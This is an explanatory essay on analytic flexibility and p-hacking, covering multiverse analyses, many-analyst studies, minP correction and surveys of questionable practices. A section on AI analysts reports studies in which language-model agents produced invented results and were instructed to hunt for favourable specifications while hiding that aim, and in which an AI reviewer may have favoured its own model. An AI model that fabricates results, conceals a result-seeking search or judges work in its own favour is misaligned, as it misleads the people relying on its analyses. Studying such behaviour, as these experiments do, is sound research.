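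Tracy and Beall also asked, fairly, how much flexibility it would take to make their finding unimpressive, since the chance of false positives in both of two independent samples is .05 × .05 = .0025. If the same specification had to succeed in both samples, about 21 independent specifications would raise the chance to 5%. If they could choose a different specification for each sample, five would be enough. If a result in just one sample would have been publishable, the chance is already 9.75% with no other flexibility. The real options overlap, so their number alone does not settle the question.

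Their next study is better evidence that different data would have led to a different analysis. In *The Impact of Weather on Women's Tendency to Wear Red or Pink*, Tracy and Beall (2014) repeated the survey with 116 women and found no effect: 11% of women on fertile days wore red or pink shirts, compared with 12% of the others (p = .92). The weather had been warmer this time, and they reasoned that women can wear revealing clothes on warm days and so have less need to wear red. They split their original data by date and found the effect in the colder months (p = .006) but not in April (p = .20). They then surveyed 209 women on cold and warm winter days and found the predicted interaction (p = .03).

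Collecting new data to test the weather hypothesis was the right response. But the theory had now been used to explain an effect, no effect, and an effect only in cold weather. Later results were mixed. *Lady in Red*, which used frequent hormone measurements, found that women wore red more often when fertile. Hone and McCullough (2020), in *Are women more likely to wear red and pink at peak fertility?*, cite a preregistered study of 157 women that found no effect. In their own two studies, they measured colour in four ways and found no compelling evidence of the effect, even on cold days. In one, women drew the outfit they would wear to a party. The interaction with temperature had a p-value of .03 when people judged the colours and .09 when software did.

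Researchers could also concede that different data would have led to a different paper, but argue that a paper should report what its authors found. Gelman and Loken sympathise, and say that their own best hypotheses often came from looking at data. But researchers who argue this can no longer say that chance would produce such a finding only 5% of the time.

### Can the history of a hypothesis affect the evidence?

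Some philosophers go further and deny that the history of a hypothesis matters at all. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. How strongly data support a hypothesis depends only on the hypothesis and the data.
2. The researcher's motives, and the time at which they thought of the hypothesis, are part of neither.
3. Therefore, motives and timing cannot weaken the support.

This is an old dispute about prediction and accommodation. A theory accommodates a fact if someone built the theory to fit it, and predicts the fact otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed only the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes thought predictions only seem special because people who propose a hypothesis in advance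 usually have other grounds for it, and those grounds provide the extra support.

The first premise does not justify using a p-value, because a p-value also depends on results that did not occur. Someone who holds that only the observed data matter, a view close to what statisticians call the likelihood principle, should therefore stop using p-values. The premise also requires all the data, and a reader of the shirt study who sees only the comparison for red and pink is seeing a selected result. Such a report is less surprising the more often it would appear if there were no effect. A choice made after seeing the data is therefore a warning that the same data may contain less favourable results, even if nobody calculated them.

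The second premise is right about motives. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, a leading critic of selective testing, agrees that a researcher's hopes do not affect what a given test shows. The premise is also right that a hypothesis proposed after seeing the data can be very well supported. In Colin Howson's example, someone draws many tickets from an urn with an unknown share of black tickets, putting each back, and then proposes that the share in the urn is close to the share drawn. The data support this hypothesis well, even though it was built from them. But the rule φ(·), which determines the test for each possible set of data, is part of how the researcher produced the result, not a motive or a matter of when the hypothesis was proposed.

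Timing can be a sign of something that does matter, so the conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. Patrick Maher imagined a person who predicts 100 coin flips and is right about the first 99. Another person watches those 99 flips and then predicts the last one. Both predict heads for the last flip, and the data are identical, but the first person is far more credible. The probability of guessing 99 flips correctly by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, so that person probably has a reliable method. Marc Lange replied that the difference nearly vanishes if the 99 flips alternate between heads and tails, because anyone can then see the pattern. Both examples suggest that a successful prediction can be evidence of a good method when the reasons for the prediction are hidden, but that predicting in advance adds no support by itself.

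Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated when a theory was built to fit them, presumably because researchers can alter the theory instead. This complicates Tracy and Beall's defence. A firm prior hypothesis makes it less likely that researchers invented the hypothesis to fit the data, but it also gives them a reason to prefer exclusions and day windows that confirm it.

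### Severe tests and overfitting

Mayo explains why some hypotheses formed after seeing the data are sound and others are not. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. When a teacher calculates a class's average test score, the claim about the average comes from the data, but it could hardly have fitted the data if it were false. By contrast, one study compared many early experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. Some strong correlations were likely by chance alone, so a researcher who picked one out afterwards would probably have had something to report even if none of the links were real.

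Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober object that Mayo uses two definitions of severity. For the class average, she asks whether the data would have fitted that particular claim if it were false. For the childhood study, she asks whether the procedure would have produced some claim or other. Mayo replies that both express one idea. The distinction matters for the shirt study because chance would rarely produce a significant result in the exact comparison that Beall and Tracy reported, but would more often produce one in at least one comparison that suited their theory. The p-value concerns only the first of these probabilities, while Mayo's criticism of selective testing depends on the second.

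A test can be severe even if some decisions were made after seeing the results. During the eclipse of 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the sun to test Einstein's theory of gravity. One set of images appeared to refute the theory, but they discarded it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo argues that they had good evidence for the exclusion, though Robert Hudson has questioned whether the evidence was good enough.

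Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, offer a different explanation, which is that a flexible theory can overfit, matching both the real pattern and the noise in the measurements. Suppose ten measurements scatter around a straight line. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through every point, but will usually predict the eleventh worse than the line does. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only if the researcher does nothing to prevent overfitting. The researcher could, for example, penalise each extra coefficient or test the curve on data they had set aside.

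Choices about colours, days and subgroups can work like extra coefficients, because each gives the analyst another way to fit the noise. New data provide a check. Gelman and Loken praise three psychologists who made this check before publishing, in *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), the published version of their essay. The psychologists had found that political extremists were more likely to see shades of grey as black or white. They repeated the study with a fixed analysis and got a p-value of .59, although the sample was large enough to give a 99% chance of significance if the first estimate was right.

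### Which error rate applies?

Mayo's view, which Rubin calls the error statistical approach, implies that error rates belong to the whole procedure that led to a result. Rubin's own view, which he calls the formal inference approach, ties the error rate to the reported claim. His main example is a researcher who finds p = .061, removes an outlier, finds p = .032 and reports only the second result. For Mayo, the procedure had two chances to produce an error, so its false-positive rate could be as high as 9.8%. The actual rate would be much closer to 5%, because the two tests share all but one of their participants. For Rubin, removing the outlier creates a new statistical null hypothesis, so the rate for the reported test is exactly 5%.

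Rubin argues that applying the 9.8% to the reported test is a fallacy of division, the mistake of treating a property of a group as a property of each member. He writes that if officials test 20 athletes for drugs and announce one positive result, the other 19 tests do not make that athlete's test less accurate. But removing an outlier is more like testing the same athlete twice and announcing only the positive result.

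Rubin accepts that the risk of error may be considerably higher than 5% for a claim about the world, as opposed to the numbers in one study. Suppose a researcher tests 20 colours of jelly bean, finds more acne only with green ones, and reports that jelly beans cause acne. Rubin concedes that hiding the other 19 results biases this claim if they are evidence that jelly beans are harmless, but not if they are inconclusive. He expects critical readers to notice the problem by asking why the researcher seems to have tested only green ones.

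That safeguard is weak because a researcher could leave the colour out of the report, and readers would then have no reason to ask the question. Rubin notes that a researcher could avoid the question this way, but maintains that the 5% would still be valid. But the 5% describes a series of experiments in which the researcher tests green jelly beans and reports the result every time. If no colour has any effect and the researcher reports only significant results, every reported effect is false.

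Jelle Goeman raised another objection to Rubin's earlier work. He argued that a correction such as Bonferroni's, which limits the chance of any error among 20 tests to 5%, also limits the chance of an error in each test, so researchers can use it to support claims about single hypotheses. Rubin answers that this confuses interchangeable parts of one joint hypothesis with distinct hypotheses. Goeman is right about the mathematics, since an error in one particular test cannot be more probable than an error in at least one of the 20. Rubin has a better case when he argues that researchers don't need such a strict limit for unrelated questions.

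Rubin's strongest argument against the error statistical approach is that, with forking paths, the error rate of the whole procedure can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many tests a researcher would have run on other samples, or which ones. He concludes that the rate for the reported claim is the only usable one, and that p-values keep their meaning in unplanned analyses. A critic would answer that not knowing the procedure's error rate is no reason to treat it as 5%. Both approaches would give the same error rate if the researcher had fixed a single test in advance, which preregistration can demonstrate.

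## How much do results change under other defensible choices?

Anyone with a study's data can run the analyses that the researcher could have chosen and see how much the results vary. In a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, one team analyses the data under every combination of defensible choices and reports all the results. In a many-analyst study, several teams each analyse the same data as they think best.

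### Running every combination

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who ran the Beatles experiment, developed a version of multiverse analysis called the specification curve. It has five steps:

1. List the choices in the analysis and the options for each.
2. Remove the options that are not defensible. According to Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, each specification should be theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant.
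3. Run every remaining combination.
4. Plot the estimates from smallest to largest, and mark under each one the choices that produced it. This plot is the specification curve.
5. Test all the results jointly.

In the earlier reaction-time example, two groups of 20 people averaged 540 and 530 milliseconds. Without one person who took 1,100 milliseconds, the second group averaged 500. Suppose a researcher had randomly assigned the first group to stay up late the night before, and by chance its members were 4 years older on average. Within each group, reactions slow by 3 milliseconds per year of age.

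The researcher could keep everyone or exclude the slow person, and could use milliseconds or their logarithms. They could also use no control variable, control for age, or control for how tired people felt during the test. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 specifications. But tiredness is probably how a late night slows people down, so controlling for it would remove much of the effect. Without that option, eight specifications remain, with these t-statistics:

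| | No control | Controlling for age |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, milliseconds | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Everyone, logarithms | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Without the slow person, milliseconds | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Without the slow person, logarithms | 2.1 | 1.6 |

(The table assumes that ages have a standard deviation of 10 years within each group, and that the slow person's age is average for their group.)

Two of the eight results are significant, and both depend on excluding the slow person and ignoring age. The choice of scale hardly matters.

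For the joint test, the researcher assumes that the late night had no effect, which would make the "late night" labels arbitrary. They shuffle the labels at random, rerun all eight specifications, and repeat this thousands of times. Then they count how often the shuffled data produce an overall pattern at least as strong as in the original data, such as a median effect at least as large or at least as many significant results.

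Two significant results out of eight would not be unusual here. The two specifications that exclude the slow person and ignore age are almost the same test, so both are significant in nearly 5% of shuffles. The same is true of the two that exclude the slow person and control for age, and these are sometimes significant when the first two are not. At least two results will therefore be significant in more than 5% of shuffles, so by this measure the eight specifications together do not provide significant evidence of an effect.

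### Many teams, one data set

A multiverse contains only the options that one team thought of. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) instead gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards (which send a player off) to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of four European countries and every referee they had met in their careers, making 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two people rated the players' skin tone from photographs. The teams commented on each other's methods before seeing each other's results, and could then revise their own methods.

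The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Twenty teams found a significant bias against players with dark skin, nine found no significant difference, and none found a significant bias against players with light skin. The teams' estimates of the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for the lightest-skinned, with a median of 1.31.

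That range exaggerates the disagreement, because the two highest estimates and the lowest were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around 2.93, for example, ran from 0.11 to 78.66. Without those three estimates, the range is 0.96 to 1.71, but the disagreement about significance remains.

Some of the variation in results may have come from controlling for players' clubs and leagues. The dataset listed only each player's club and league at the time of collection, but the red cards came from whole careers, and many players had probably moved. One team leader found that these controls might explain some of the non-significant results. Silberzahn and colleagues asked the ten teams that had included the controls to rerun their analyses without them, but let each team decide which version to submit.

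Differences in the analysts' expertise and prior expectations did not readily explain the spread of results, and neither did the ratings they gave each other's methods. However, *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a many-analyst study in epidemiology, cites a later analysis in which the methods that peers had more confidence in gave more similar results.

In a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The results ranged from large negative to large positive effects. Breznau and colleagues recorded the teams' decisions in detail and expected them to explain much of the variation, but 95.2% of it remained unexplained (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026, *ForkSCOPE*).

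In finance, Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about how well a market works. Menkveld and colleagues called the variation between the teams' results the "nonstandard error". Gao and Xiao report that it was similar in size to the standard error. A published standard error or confidence interval usually covers only variation between samples, so it can leave out a source of uncertainty about as large as the one it includes.

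*The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a neuroscience study in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams prepared the images the same way, and their conclusions differed.

### A random sample of published findings

Organisers of many-analyst studies may pick questions on which they expect disagreement. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) examined how robust ordinary findings are, using a random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts per study received the original data and one claim to test, and 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses in total.

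The effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 34% of the reanalyses and within 0.20 in 57%. Conclusions were more stable than effect sizes, with 74% of reanalyses supporting the original claim, 24% finding no effect or being inconclusive, and 2% finding the opposite.

All the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion in 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half of them agreed in 80. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing, all five reanalyses of a study would agree in only about 22% of studies, so some findings are much more robust than others. Complete agreement was more common for experiments (nearly half) than for observational studies (less than a third), probably because experiments leave fewer choices open. Larger samples and more experienced analysts made no clear difference.

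The median effect was also larger in the original studies, at 0.43 standard deviations compared with 0.35 in the reanalyses. Aczel and colleagues point out that the original researchers may have favoured large effects, the reanalysts may have favoured small ones, or both.

The sample left out studies whose data were unavailable or whose published results could not be reproduced with the original methods, so the literature as a whole may be less robust than these figures suggest. The reanalysts also had access to the original articles, which may have led some to copy the original methods and others to look for something new to say.

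### Different answers or different questions?

Teams can disagree because they answered different questions. According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, sociologists who reanalysed the football study found four interpretations of the research question and blamed this ambiguity for the spread in results. For example, a team that controls for position asks whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards than light-skinned players in the same position, while a team that doesn't control for it asks whether they receive more overall. If dark-skinned players more often play in positions that involve hard tackles, the teams can reach different answers and both be right.

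Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, made a similar criticism of the immigration study. The data contained several measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, in areas such as jobs, pensions, health care and housing. Immigration could plausibly reduce support for unemployment benefits but not for pensions. Most estimates were close to zero, in line with an earlier study that mostly failed to support the hypothesis. Much of the variation was between results from the same team, and researchers routinely report such variation in their own articles.

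Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test of the hypothesis. This defence is reasonable, because a vague hypothesis gives a researcher more ways to find a favourable result. But Engzell's points weaken the more alarming reading, that 73 teams gave wildly different answers to one precise question. The unexplained 95.2% is also not evidence that the results were random, since each result follows from the team's code. The recorded decisions may have mattered in combinations that the statistical model missed.

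Some of the spread also comes from mistakes and poor methods. Aczel and colleagues had other researchers check a subset of the reanalyses and found no sign that inadequate methods explained the disagreement, but they accept that some weak analyses may have remained among both the originals and the reanalyses.

The share of teams that find an effect in a many-analyst study is not the probability that the effect exists. In the football study, 20 of the 29 teams (69%) found statistically significant evidence of bias, but all the teams used the same data and would share any flaw in it. The spread of results shows that favourable results are often available to someone who wants them, but not that researchers usually pick them.

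New data can help to explain why two analyses disagree. Aczel and colleagues imagine a study in which only one of two analyses supports a claim. If the same analysis supports the claim in every replication and the other never does, the difference between them matters and may reveal something about the subject. If one supports it in some replications and the other does in others, the original disagreement was probably due to chance.

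### AI analysts

Human many-analyst studies are slow and expensive. Menkveld's took 343 researchers a combined 27 years of work. Several groups have therefore repeated the exercise with AI agents, language models that can write and run code on their own. Using agents also lets the organisers assign each analyst a preferred result, which is hard to do with people.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models. The models analysed the football data, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and US election surveys on television news and political views. All analyses of the same data had to estimate the same quantity, which removed one source of disagreement. Another AI system reviewed the analyses and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. The remaining results still varied widely, much as those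 of human analysts do. For television news, they included both positive and negative effects.

Bertran and colleagues gave each agent one of five sets of instructions. Some agents received neutral instructions, while others were told that the hypothesis was probably false or probably true. The other two groups were told to search exhaustively for the specification that most favoured the hypothesis, and one of these groups was also told to hide this aim. Depending on the data set, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among agents told to search and hide this aim than among agents told that the hypothesis was probably false.

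Telling agents what to expect made a modest difference to their results, and telling them to search made a large one. The modest effect of expectations fits the football study, in which analysts' expectations did not explain their results. The AI reviewer rejected 57% of the analyses from agents told to search and hide it, compared with 23% from neutral agents. These rejections narrowed the gap in results but did not close it, so some of the searching produced work that looked sound. The reviewer used the same model as one of the four analysts, and rejected that model's analyses least often (18%, against 26% to 48% for the others). That model may have done better work, or the reviewer may have been biased in its favour.

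AI agents may also state fewer of these choices than a reader needs, but this did not always matter. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the published method of one human team from the football study, their estimates clustered around that team's result.

Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents ten years of trading data for a large stock-market fund and asked them to test six hypotheses similar to Menkveld's. A single choice sometimes explained nearly all the disagreement. For example, the choice between measuring trading volume in dollars and in shares explained 95% of the variation in the volume estimates. Agents that used dollars found volume had risen by about 6% a year, while those that counted shares found it had fallen by about 5%. Both can be right if fewer shares changed hands at higher prices.

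The agents then received reviews from other AI agents. Many changed their methods, but the spread stayed almost the same. Finally, they saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same type of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but across all agents it grew for some hypotheses and shrank for others. Much of the agreement came from imitation and so is not additional evidence for a result. On one hypothesis, 71% of the agents using a different measure switched to the one in the top-rated reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents using dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars.

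AI agents may also miss options that people would consider. All 150 agents estimated a trend over the whole period, whereas 58% of Menkveld's teams used relative changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao suggest that the wording of the agents' instructions may have caused part of this difference.

### Correcting for the best of many specifications

A researcher who has run many specifications could report the most favourable one and correct its p-value for the search. Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, propose a method that uses the smallest p-value, hence "minP":

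1. Run all the specifications and note the smallest p-value.
2. Shuffle the outcome or the treatment among the participants, which breaks any link between the two.
3. Run all the specifications on the shuffled data and again note the smallest p-value.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, for example 1,000.

The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which the smallest p-value is at least as small as the one in the real data. In other words, for m specifications,

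corrected p = Pr(smallest of the m p-values ≤ smallest observed p-value, if there is no effect)

Mandl and colleagues describe a study that linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having a boy (p = .0034). The researchers had also tested many other foods. When critics randomly shuffled the babies' sexes among the mothers, at least one food had a p-value that small about 28% of the time.

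The minP method retains more power than the Bonferroni correction because it takes into account how similar the specifications' results are. Suppose the smallest of 48 p-values is .01. Bonferroni multiplies it by 48, which gives .48. If the 48 specifications always gave identical results, searching through them would make no difference, and the minP method would leave the p-value at .01. If they were independent, it would give 1 − 0.99⁴⁸ = .38, and real specifications fall between these two cases.

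Mandl and colleagues tested the minP method on 48 ways of analysing whether oxygen levels in the blood during brain surgery affect complications. They replaced the real complications with random ones, so that no effect existed. At least one analysis was significant in 70% of samples of 100 operations and in 76% of samples of 3,000. About 24 to 28 independent tests would produce the same rates, so the Bonferroni correction, which adjusts for all 48, is too strict. The minP method kept the false-positive rate at 5%. In small samples of the real data, it also found more significant results than Bonferroni did.

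The correction does not account for specifications that the researcher tried but left out. Shuffling is also harder to use in observational studies. If older patients receive a treatment more often, shuffling the treatment breaks its link with age as well as its link with the outcome. The shuffled data then no longer show what the real data would look like if the treatment had no effect. Mandl and colleagues mention more complex methods for such cases.

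### Which specifications belong in the set?

Adding poor specifications to a multiverse can hide a real effect. Mandl and colleagues imagine 99 unsuitable analyses that show no effect and one good analysis that shows a strong, real effect. The median effect is zero, so a joint test based on the median will probably miss the real effect. The minP method will probably detect it because it uses only the smallest p-value.

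But if 99 sound analyses find nothing and one badly biased analysis finds a strong effect, the minP method will treat the biased result as strong evidence. In the earlier example, controlling for clinic visits made a useless drug that causes nausea appear to prevent an illness. Shuffling would not remove this error, because the false association is in the real data but not in the shuffled data.

Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad object that most multiverse analyses do not justify their choice of alternatives. They warn that a multiverse built without this justification can become an analytic "black hole", as Balaji and colleagues recount. Two options belong in the same multiverse if there is no good reason to prefer one of them. If one is better, including the other adds error and makes the conclusion look more uncertain than it is.

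In the late-night example, the results depend heavily on this judgement. A researcher who thinks age should always be held constant would keep only the four specifications that control for it, none of which is significant. Another who considers 1,100 milliseconds an obvious lapse of attention would keep only the four that exclude the slow person, two of which are significant. A researcher who already knows the results can choose which specifications to include in the multiverse to get a favourable answer, just as they could choose a single specification.

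Gao and Xiao tried to reduce this risk by dividing the work between AI agents. One listed the options for analysing a published study, and another rejected the invalid ones before anyone had run the alternatives. Across ten studies from a management journal, the share of specifications that supported the main conclusion, with a significant result in the same direction, ranged from 0% to 78%. But the second agent also chose the significance test, and in three studies it rejected the researchers' own main choice as invalid. These percentages therefore depend heavily on its judgement, and another reviewer might reasonably disagree.

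The percentages also depend on how many specifications use each option. In one study, the conclusion held in 58% of the specifications with the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those with an alternative definition. If each definition accounts for half of the specifications, the overall figure is 30%. Dropping the alternative would raise it to 58%, and adding a second alternative with the same 2% rate would lower it to about 21%. Giving every specification equal weight is also a choice, and some methods, such as Bayesian model averaging, weight them differently. Reporting the results for each definition separately is more informative, because readers can then decide which definition fits the question and see its result.

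## How often do published results rest on favourable choices?

To find out how often researchers choose an analysis because its result is favourable, methodologists have run anonymous surveys, compared earlier and later versions of the same research, and looked for suspicious patterns in published p-values. Surveys can show that many researchers have made such a choice at least once, but not how many findings it changed. Comparing versions shows what changed, but seldom why. Patterns in p-values can show that selection took place, but usually not which kind.

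### What researchers admit

The best-known survey, published in 2012, went to 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, of whom 2,155 responded. It asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable practices. To encourage honesty, the survey team told some respondents that the size of a donation to charity would depend on a truthfulness score calculated from their answers.

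| Practice | Admitted without the incentive | Admitted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcomes | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data | 55.9% | 58.0% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Rounding a p-value down, such as .054 to .05 | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Stopping early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |

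Most people who admitted to a practice thought it was defensible. None of the survey's ten questions covered choosing control variables to get a result, but in a later survey of criminologists, 32% said they had selectively dropped control variables based on p-values.

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, argued that the psychologists' survey exaggerated the problem. Some questions were ambiguous. For example, a careful researcher who runs dozens of extra checks and has no room to publish them all could truthfully admit to not reporting every outcome. The survey also counted how many people had ever used a practice, not how often they used it, so a high count doesn't show that the practice is frequent.

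Fiedler and Schwarz put more specific questions to 1,138 German psychologists, asking for example about unreported outcomes "that are relevant for a finding". Anyone who admitted a practice also estimated the percentage of their published findings it applied to. This gives

prevalence = share of researchers who ever did it × average share of their findings affected

For example, 47% of respondents had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, but the prevalence was 10%, which implies that those respondents did this for about a fifth of their findings. For rounding down p-values, the figures were 22% and 3.9%. Across the ten practices, the share of respondents who admitted to a practice was about five times its prevalence.

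The lower figures are more relevant for deciding how far to trust a published result, but they depend on researchers remembering and honestly reporting how often they used each practice. Each figure also covers only one of the ten practices, any of which can make a finding unreliable.

Question wording can also lower admission rates. The researchers who ran the American survey asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices. Those who could answer only "yes" or "no" admitted to 3.8 practices on average, while those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Apparently, some people who had used a practice once or twice answered "no" to the yes-or-no question. On the longer scale, 64% of admissions were "once or twice" and only 10% were "frequently".

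Newer surveys cover more fields, but their totals include many practices unrelated to data analysis. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* asked about 25 practices. Depending on the practice, between 10% and 64% of Danish respondents admitted to it at least once in recent publications, and the most common was citing one's own work too much. In *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity*, 1,573 researchers in Portugal admitted to an average of 4.3 out of twelve practices, most often listing authors who had contributed too little and citing papers without consulting the primary source. A total such as "91% of researchers admit questionable practices" is therefore a poor measure of how many choose analyses by their results.

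Admission rates also vary with who is asked and what period the question covers. According to *Questionable Research Practices*, a synthesis of such surveys, students admitted some practices more often than researchers with doctorates. Surveys that asked about the last three years had higher admission rates than those that specified no period, even though a whole career offers more opportunities. The surveys differed in many other ways, which may explain this.

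### Comparing versions of the same research

Doctoral dissertations often report every hypothesis a student tested, so they can serve as a record of the results before publication. *The Chrysalis Effect* compared dissertations in management research with the journal articles drawn from them. The ratio of supported to unsupported hypotheses was 0.82 to 1 in the dissertations and 1.94 to 1 in the articles, so the share of supported hypotheses rose from 45% to 66%.

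Researchers had dropped non-significant hypotheses, added significant ones, reversed the predicted direction of others and altered the data. Dropping hypotheses could explain the whole increase in the ratio of supported to unsupported hypotheses. If 45 of 100 hypotheses are supported, leaving out 32 of the 55 unsupported ones raises the ratio from 0.82 to 1.96. This misleads readers about how often the theory succeeded, but does not change the results of the remaining tests. A later comparison of the same kind found that control variables were among the factors associated with unsupported hypotheses becoming supported, which is closer to p-hacking than dropping hypotheses is. It also linked more prestigious journals to more questionable practices.

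These comparisons don't rely on researchers to answer honestly, as surveys do, but a change between versions can have a good reason. An examiner may have found a mistake in the dissertation, or a journal may have asked for a shorter paper.

Medical researchers can compare publications with their protocols. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite an analysis of Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical evidence, where 46.8% of publications had a major change in outcomes since the protocol. They also cite a review of Danish randomised trials which found that, per trial, half of the outcomes on benefits and 65% of those on harms were incompletely reported. When no earlier version exists, researchers can sometimes reconstruct one. Lenz and Sahn did this by rerunning political science regressions without their control variables.

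### A bump just below .05

If there is no effect and the analysis was fixed in advance, all p-values are equally likely, so about as many should fall between .040 and .045 as between .045 and .050. If there is a real effect, smaller p-values are more common, so the first interval should contain more. Publication bias in favour of significant results does not change this, because results in both intervals are significant. More p-values in the second interval would therefore suggest that researchers made analysis choices that brought some results just below .05.

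*The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (Head, Holman and colleagues, 2015) used software to extract p-values from the open-access papers in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research. It counted one p-value per results section so that papers with many tests would not dominate.

| Field | .040 to .045 | .045 to .050 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and health | 1,477 | 1,785 |
| Multidisciplinary | 638 | 750 |
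| Biology | 350 | 423 |
| Psychology and cognitive science | 29 | 50 |
| Ten other fields | 93 | 112 |

The excess was statistically significant in each of the four named fields, and Head and colleagues concluded that p-hacking is widespread. But the second interval contains only 533 more p-values than the first, roughly 0.5% of the about 111,000 significant ones. The number of p-hacked results could be much larger, because p-hacking can also produce p-values well below .045. Nearly three quarters of the significant p-values were below .025, which Head and colleagues took as a sign that most of the effects were real.

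They also examined twelve sets of studies that biologists had combined in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies on one question. Only one set, on whether animals choose mates similar to themselves, had a significant bump, with 7 p-values in the first interval and 17 in the second. The original papers had reported six of the 17 as "p < 0.05" when the true value was higher. Without these six, the bump was no longer significant, so at least part of it came from misreported p-values rather than from the choice of analysis.

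Head and colleagues judged that p-hacking probably inflates the averages in meta-analyses but rarely changes their conclusions. Researchers are most tempted to p-hack small studies, which get little weight in the average. In ecology and evolution, meta-analyses also often use results that were not the main point of the original paper, so researchers had little reason to p-hack them. This second reason does not apply to a meta-analysis of medical trials or psychology experiments that uses each study's main result.

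Economists have found a similar bunching of published results just past the significance threshold. Many of them, including Abel Brodeur and colleagues, used caliper tests, which compare how many test statistics fall slightly above and slightly below a threshold such as 1.96. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2024) avoids this method because true effects can produce the same pattern. If many studies investigate effects that give a z of about 2.2 on average, then even without p-hacking, more results will fall just above 1.96 than just below it.

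### P-hacking that leaves no bump

Whether p-hacking produces a bump in p-values just below .05 depends on which result the researcher reports. Suppose someone runs twenty independent tests of an effect that does not exist and reports the smallest p-value. The formula for several independent tests gives a 4.4% chance that this p-value falls between .040 and .045 and a 4.0% chance that it falls between .045 and .050, so there is no bump. It will be below .025 in 62% of the cases where it is significant. A literature made up entirely of such false positives would therefore look as if it contained real effects.

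If the researcher instead stops at the first significant result, the significant p-values will be spread evenly between 0 and .05. There is still no bump just below .05, but the number of p-values drops suddenly above it, because researchers with non-significant results kept searching. A bump appears only if a researcher's different analyses give similar p-values. Someone who gets .06, changes a minor detail and gets .048 will stop there, whereas someone who tries every option might find and report .02.

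Elliott and colleagues worked out these patterns for several kinds of search. When researchers stop at the first significant result, trying different ways to calculate the standard error produces a clear bump. Trying different control variables produces one only if the true effects are small or zero. When researchers report the smallest p-value, neither kind of search produces a bump.

They then simulated samples of 5,000 p-values in which no effect was real and half of the researchers p-hacked. The table shows how often two tests detected the p-hacking. The bump test is the kind Head and colleagues used. The combined test also checks the rest of the distribution, including whether it has more very small p-values than honest analyses could produce.

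| What the researchers varied | Which result they reported | Bump test | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three control variables | First significant | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Three control variables | Smallest p-value | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Standard error in a time series | First significant | 22.0% | 22.1% |
| Standard error in a time series | Smallest p-value | 3.3% | 7.7% |

Both tests are designed to raise a false alarm in at most about 5% of honest samples, so a detection rate near 5% means they are practically useless. Head and colleagues had far more p-values near the threshold than these simulated samples, which makes a small bump easier to detect but doesn't help if there is no bump.

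Publication bias makes a positive test result hard to interpret. When Elliott and colleagues made significant results ten times as likely to be published, the combined test detected a problem in 99.9% of samples in both cases involving control variables. The test could not distinguish p-hacking from unpublished studies as the cause.

### Hidden analyses or hidden studies?

In *How Prevalent Is Dumb P-Hacking?*, the psychologist Schimmack argues that unpublished studies are the larger problem. Measuring extra control variables, or adding participants until a result is significant, takes effort and often fails. It is more efficient to run several small studies and publish only those that worked, or to measure several outcomes.

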